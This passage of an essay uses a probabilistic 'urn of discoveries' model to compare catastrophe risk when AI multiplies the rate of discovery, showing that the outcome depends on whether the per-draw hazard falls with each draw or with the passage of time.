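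The two urns are indistinguishable for the first ten years. After that, the fixed urn is empty and its danger is over, while people keep drawing from the growing one. A fixed urn with many more balls would give the same figures as the growing urn for the whole century, so the difference depends on whether people run out of discoveries within the period we care about. The difference would also be smaller if repeats became more common and only new discoveries were dangerous.

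If the urn never runs out and the hazard per draw never falls, disaster is certain to happen eventually, however fast people draw. The average wait is 10,000 draws, which takes 1,000 years without AI and 100 years with it. People have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls quickly enough, and the effect of AI then depends on what makes the hazard fall.

Suppose the hazard per draw starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves with every 1,000 draws, because people learn from each discovery how to handle the next. The total risk over the whole future is about 13 per cent, whether people make ten draws a year or a hundred. Now suppose the hazard halves every hundred years instead, because institutions improve at a pace that doesn't depend on the number of draws. Without AI, people make ten draws a year, or 1,000 before each halving, so the total risk is again about 13 per cent. With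 AI, they make a hundred draws a year, or 10,000 before each halving, and the total risk rises to about 76 per cent.
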